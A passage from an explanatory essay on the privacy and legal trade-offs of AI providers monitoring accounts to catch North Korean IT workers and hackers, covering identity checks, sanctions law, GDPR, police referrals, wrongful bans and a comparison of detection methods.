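Identity checks could still catch mistakes that only show up when a provider compares documents, like the two passport photos in the Huntress case. A provider that held thousands of documents could search them for such matches, but a breach could expose them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. A similar breach at an AI provider could give IT workers more identities to use.

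Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some have no official ID, and others live in countries whose documents the provider doesn't accept. A dissident or somebody hiding from an abusive partner may have a valid passport but also a good reason not to link it to their conversations. Anthropic already asks security professionals to verify themselves if their work triggers its safeguards. Limiting checks to risky capabilities excludes far fewer people than checking everyone, but it would let a North Korean who only wants help with a web page avoid them.

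### What US sanctions law requires

American companies may not provide services to North Korea without permission from the US government, or do business with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list. Civil liability is strict, so a company can break the rules without knowing it. A provider that sells a $20 subscription to a North Korean government programmer posing as an Ohio resident has probably broken these rules. If a listed person pays for a subscription, the provider may have to freeze the money and report it within ten business days.

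The law doesn't specifically require a provider to read conversations. The Treasury recommends controls that fit each company's risks. When it sets a penalty, it considers what the company knew and how good its controls were, so it would probably be more lenient with a provider fooled by an excellent forgery than with one that ignored a North Korean internet address.

In 2020, the cryptocurrency company BitGo paid $98,830 in a settlement with the Treasury. It had recorded its users' IP addresses for security but hadn't used them to identify customers in sanctioned places. An AI provider also has its users' IP addresses already, so it would have trouble justifying a failure to check them. This is a strong legal reason to screen account data, but a much weaker one to store every conversation.

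The law also gives companies a reason to ban too many people. A provider may have to pay a penalty for serving a North Korean, but it usually loses only a subscription if it bans an innocent user. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed accounts it had linked to sanctioned places by IP address. Some belonged to people who had only visited Iran or had Iranian backgrounds, and Slack apologised. AI providers have the same incentive and more data that they could misinterpret.

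### What European data-protection law limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows monitoring for misuse but requires a legal basis for it. Google mainly relies on the "legitimate interests" basis for detecting fraud, abuse and security problems in Gemini. To use this basis, a company has to show that the processing is necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh its interest.

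The GDPR also allows processing that is needed to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, so a provider can't rely on American sanctions alone. The EU has its own sanctions on North Korea, which may justify screening customers against EU sanctions lists. It would be harder to argue that they justify keeping the conversations of a teacher in Germany for two years because a classifier flagged them by mistake.

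The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It doesn't set a number of days, so a provider has to defend its own choice. Anthropic could defend keeping data for 30 days by showing how many serious cases it would have missed with seven. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published such a comparison.

European law may also limit automatic bans. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to a credit score because lenders relied on it so heavily. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic.

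Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious than losing a job or a loan, so the rule may not cover many account bans. A freelancer who depends on Claude for all their work would have a stronger case. The Uber ruling also suggests that it may not be enough for an employee to approve every classifier decision without really examining it.

### The case for closer monitoring

Anthropic makes the best case for storing conversations. It argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each request and immediately discards it can't see the whole operation. The Russian freelancers who built software for a drone swarm are a good example, since only one of their nine accounts contained anything other than ordinary work. OpenAI agrees that context is important and disagrees with Anthropic mainly about who should hold the data.

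Some of these operations last much longer than 30 days. The Russian spies used AI for at least five months, so a 30-day window would cover at most about a fifth of that time. This can be enough to detect an operation that is active every day, but not to reconstruct how it began. Outside tips may also arrive long after the relevant conversations, but if a tip includes an email address, the provider can check it against sign-up records even if the conversations are gone.

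Account monitoring also affects the privacy of victims. The Americans whose identities Chapman's workers used had much more at stake than a user whose login address a provider checks against a list. Spies who break into an email account also expose the private messages of everyone who wrote to it. A provider that refuses to monitor its users may protect their privacy while leaving these victims less protected.

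This is a good argument for effective monitoring, but each method has to be judged separately. Storing everyone's coding questions does little for victims of identity theft if the provider can't tell a North Korean's questions from anyone else's. Determined hackers can also switch to models they run themselves, while most ordinary users will stay and accept the monitoring.

### Chilled speech and reports to the police

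People may avoid sensitive subjects if they think somebody is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the readers who stayed away were probably just curious or worried about how it would look.

The effect could be larger for chatbots, because people tell them things they wouldn't type into an encyclopedia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have protections similar to those for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. His company would benefit from such a rule, but the argument could still be right.

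Providers can correctly reply that a private company's software scanning for hacking is very different from a government spying on its citizens. But a user deciding whether to ask about a North Korean missile may not know what the software looks for or who will see the result. Strict limits on human access help only if users know about them and believe them.

The distinction between companies and governments is also less clear when companies report their users. Under its policy on government data requests, in force since 1 January, OpenAI discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A false job application isn't such an emergency, so police would normally need legal process to get an IT worker's conversations.

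That policy covers requests from governments, but companies also contact the authorities on their own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so the total does not show whether referrals are rising. The company plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

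Anthropic has also reported users. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second case within six weeks, in which a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant, points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

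These cases involve violence and show little about how the companies treat suspected sanctions violations. In the North Korean cases, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had shared findings with the authorities. How much this affects privacy depends on what they shared. An internet address already linked to North Korea reveals little about anyone else, but an IT worker's conversations may contain an employer's confidential code and personal details of the person whose identity the worker stole.

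Data stored for safety can also be used for other purposes. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times's copyright case. OpenAI objected, but a company can't rule out court demands for its records, so the only reliable way to avoid handing over data is not to have it.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

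Even a good detector will flag some innocent people. The harm depends on how the provider handles the flag. If a human reviewer finds the mistake within a day, the user may never notice. If the provider automatically closes the account, a freelancer could lose access to work in progress without knowing why.

Appeals are difficult in these cases because explaining exactly which signals a provider used would help real operators avoid detection. But without any explanation, the user has to guess which of several hundred conversations caused the problem. The provider could at least name the general reason, such as a suspected sanctions violation, and tell the user what evidence would help.

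Identity checks may be more useful at this stage than at sign-up. In the earlier invented example, 820 accounts remained after two signals, and 100 of them belonged to honest users. Asking those 820 people for identification would expose far fewer documents than asking all 10 million users. Some North Koreans would pass with stolen identities, so the provider should treat a valid passport as one more piece of evidence. It should also offer another way to appeal, such as a letter from a client.

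OpenAI promises "clear review processes" in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. Under Private Safety Processing, a business can investigate an alert in its own records and choose what to show OpenAI in an appeal. An ordinary user has a copy of the conversations but usually doesn't know what the alert was about.

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses. These figures cover all kinds of violations, so they don't show how often it wrongly suspects somebody of working for North Korea. A low reversal rate could mean either that most bans are correct or that innocent users give up and open an account with a competitor.

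An independent review of a random sample of bans would be more informative. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* criticises Anthropic for setting its models' safeguards "without any real public governance structure". The same criticism applies to bans, because the company that wrongly accused a user normally also decides the appeal.

### Korean speakers and people in the wrong place

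Mistakes in monitoring would affect some users more than others. Some of the signals that OpenAI considered consistent with North Korean hackers, such as writing in Korean, also fit millions of South Koreans.

A more precise language signal could be worse for North Korean refugees, because a provider that relied on spelling could accuse them of working for the government they had escaped. Genians got good evidence from North Korean words and spellings, but about 34,000 North Koreans have fled to the South, and many of them presumably still use some of these. Even if only one in ten used ChatGPT, they would outnumber the 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers whom the sanctions monitors counted abroad in early 2025.

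OpenAI had evidence of misuse beyond the use of Korean when it banned the Korean-language accounts, and even then it declined to blame North Korea. Investigators should treat language this way. It can help them understand an account that other evidence has already made suspicious, but it shouldn't be the reason for opening an investigation.

Location has similar problems. A disguised connection may hide a North Korean, but it may also belong to an Iranian journalist or an employee whose company routes all its traffic through another country. A provider that can't legally serve a region may still have to block people there, but it should tell them that the law is the reason instead of implying that they have done something malicious.

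### Comparing the options

The methods differ both in whom they are likely to find and in how much they reveal about everyone else:

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching account data to known indicators | Known operators, including IT workers | New operators and clean identities | Email, internet and payment details |
| Checking each request and discarding it | Openly harmful requests | Ordinary work and attacks split into small steps | Conversations to software, briefly |
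| Storing conversations for 30 days | Attacks spread over many requests | IT workers doing ordinary work | Conversations to software, and some to staff |
| Storage under the customer's control | Similar attacks within one organisation | Consumer accounts and dishonest customers | Conversations to software, alerts to the customer |
| Clio | New patterns shared by many users | Small groups and ordinary work | Group descriptions, then accounts if staff investigate |
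| Identity checks | People with many accounts and few documents | Stolen identities and facilitators | Passports and faces |

Matching account data is probably the best first step for finding fraudulent IT workers. It fits how Anthropic found them, sanctions law already gives providers a reason to do it, and it doesn't require reading honest users' conversations. Because matching depends on recent leads, a provider would gain more from employers reporting the email addresses of fraudulent hires than from storing code for another month.

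Hacking is different because the conversations may contain the attack itself. This makes it easier to justify storing them for a limited time, especially when the model can carry out much of a break-in. For large companies, storage under the customer's control seems better than storage by the provider, as long as someone at the company reads the alerts. But it makes comparing accounts at different companies harder, and that comparison may be the only way to notice that one group is using all of them.

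Universal identity checks look like the worst trade-off for this problem. They would collect identity documents from millions of people, but the group they are meant to stop specialises in using other people's documents and could still pass.
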